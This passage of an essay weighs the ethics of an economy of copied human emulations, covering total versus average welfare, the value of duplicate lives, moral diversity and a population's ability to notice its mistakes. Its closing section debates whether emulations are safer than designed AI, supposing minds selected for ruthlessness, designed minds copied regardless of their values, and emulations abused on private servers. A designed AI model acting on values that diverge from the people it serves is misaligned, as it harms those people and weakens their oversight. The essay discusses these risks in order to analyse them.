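| Copying | Lawyers | Well-being of each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limited by law, high pay | 3,000 | 7 | 21,000 |
| Unlimited, lives only just worth living | 1,000,000 | 0.01 | 10,000 |
| Unlimited, workers who love life | 1,000,000 | 3 | 3,000,000 |

Unlimited copying produces either the largest total wellbeing or the smallest, and in both cases average wellbeing is lower than under the legal limit. If their lives were only just worth living, 2.1 million lawyers would match the total wellbeing of the 3,000 on high pay, and an emulation economy could easily add more lawyers. Derek Parfit used the name "Repugnant Conclusion" for this sort of result, in which enough lives barely worth living outweigh a smaller number of fulfilled ones.

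The total also depends on how much repeated lives count. In *Replication Ethics*, Kent (2019) asks whether running the same life many times is worth many times as much as running it once, or only about the same. If every repetition counts in full, it would be efficient to scan one person and copy her instead of scanning many people. Working emulations would have different experiences, but a thousand copies who start from the same saved state and draft similar clauses for an hour would have nearly identical lives. If near-duplicates add little value, the totals for unlimited copying are much too high. *For The People Who Are Still Alive* suggests another reason not to count copies, since someone might want the largest possible proportion of their future selves to be happy without wanting more future selves.

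People alive today want different things from the future. In another post on Econlib (2016), Caplan says that Hanson's scenario is very bright because biological humans would become immensely rich. Someone who mainly wants to be rich might vote for it, while someone who wants descendants who share their politics or their love of idleness might vote against it. It is also unclear how much such wishes should count, since few of us would let our great-grandparents' wishes decide how we live.

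People who value moral diversity would object to a population copied from a thousand people even if all of them were happy and kind. In the discussion of the 2025 essay, one participant objected to choosing the first emulations for their philosophical ability, because philosophically able people are much more likely to be atheists and many others would not feel represented. Maximizing total welfare can also conflict with diversity, since a utilitarian who knew which clan got the most happiness from each machine might want to copy only that clan.

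A population also needs some way to notice its moral mistakes. Forethought argues that societies became less cruel and discriminatory largely because the victims protested, went on strike and persuaded others. Chickens cannot do this, and people kill some 200 million of them a day. Forethought fears that people could design digital minds that never complain and even enjoy their servitude, though the servitude might still be bad for them. Selection could also produce emulations that rarely complain, without anyone designing them, because employers would not copy the people most likely to complain.

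Small minorities have sometimes noticed moral wrongs that most people missed. Nine of the twelve founders of the committee that began campaigning against the British slave trade in 1787 were Quakers. A thousand people chosen for emulation because of their productivity would probably include no Quakers.

Oesterheld suggests that emulations would care more about animals than we do, because they would have no reason to farm them, and would be much less likely to dismiss a mind because it runs on a computer. But he also suggests that people who seldom suffer may care less about the suffering of others. Emulations would have less money for charity than today's elites, and they might find enough meaning in their jobs that they wouldn't look for it in moral causes. He thinks such arguments should shift our estimates by a few percentage points at most.

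A vast population of happy, like-minded workers could do best on total welfare but worst on diversity and the ability to correct mistakes. We are unsure which of these standards is right, which is a reason to give extra weight to the ability to correct mistakes. A population that kept its dissenters could later discover that it had been using the wrong standard.

### Whether emulations are safer because they are human

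Some people would accept these risks because they trust designed AI even less. *Alignment as uploading with more steps* argues that copying a person may be the only practical way to make a smarter mind that shares that person's values. A typical emulation would care at least a little about its original and would not want her dead. The essay concludes that a world of competing emulations would be worth living in, and more interesting than one run by a benevolent machine.

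Several readers disagreed. One feared that people would run emulations on private servers and do whatever they liked to them. This reader argued that governments would not protect the emulations for long, because emulations on private servers could never rise up against those governments. Another reader pointed out that some humans are dangerous, such as a charming executive who seemed to place no moral value on other people, or religious settlers who wanted communities where nobody could disagree. *3. Uploading* makes the more general point that emulations would differ in their values because humans do.

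The essay's defender replied that if some emulations were evil, the others would band together and enforce norms, as people do now. Both this reply and the claim that a typical emulation would care about its original depend on most emulations being fairly ordinary people. We trust strangers because we know roughly what people are like, but economic selection could fill the population with emulations who are unlike most people today.

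The change could be for the better. In 2012 Ernest O'Boyle and colleagues found a correlation of about −0.1 between psychopathic traits and job performance. At that correlation, the most psychopathic 1 per cent of humanity would supply about 2 of the 1,000 clans, instead of the 10 expected by chance. But if companies rewarded ruthlessness and the correlation were +0.1, that group would supply about 35. Oesterheld adds that once companies wanted to scan children, psychopathic parents might be more willing than others to offer theirs, and such traits run in families.

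Designed AI would also face selection. Another reader imagined a company that uses only emulations competing with one that designs minds from scratch, giving them a working memory of a million items and a hundred other improvements. The essay's defender hoped that regulation would stop the second company, or that emulations would learn to improve themselves without losing their values. If the second company won, customers would still buy whichever of its minds did the most work, and the company would copy those minds regardless of their values. Its engineers could at least try to give the minds good values directly, but if they failed, the minds would lack the ordinary human attachments that an emulation starts with.

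Those attachments would be less of an advantage if employers selected against them. Caplan expects only a modest difference between emulations and designed AI, because companies would choose the most robot-like people to copy. If he is right, emulations' human origins would matter least in the most competitive trades.
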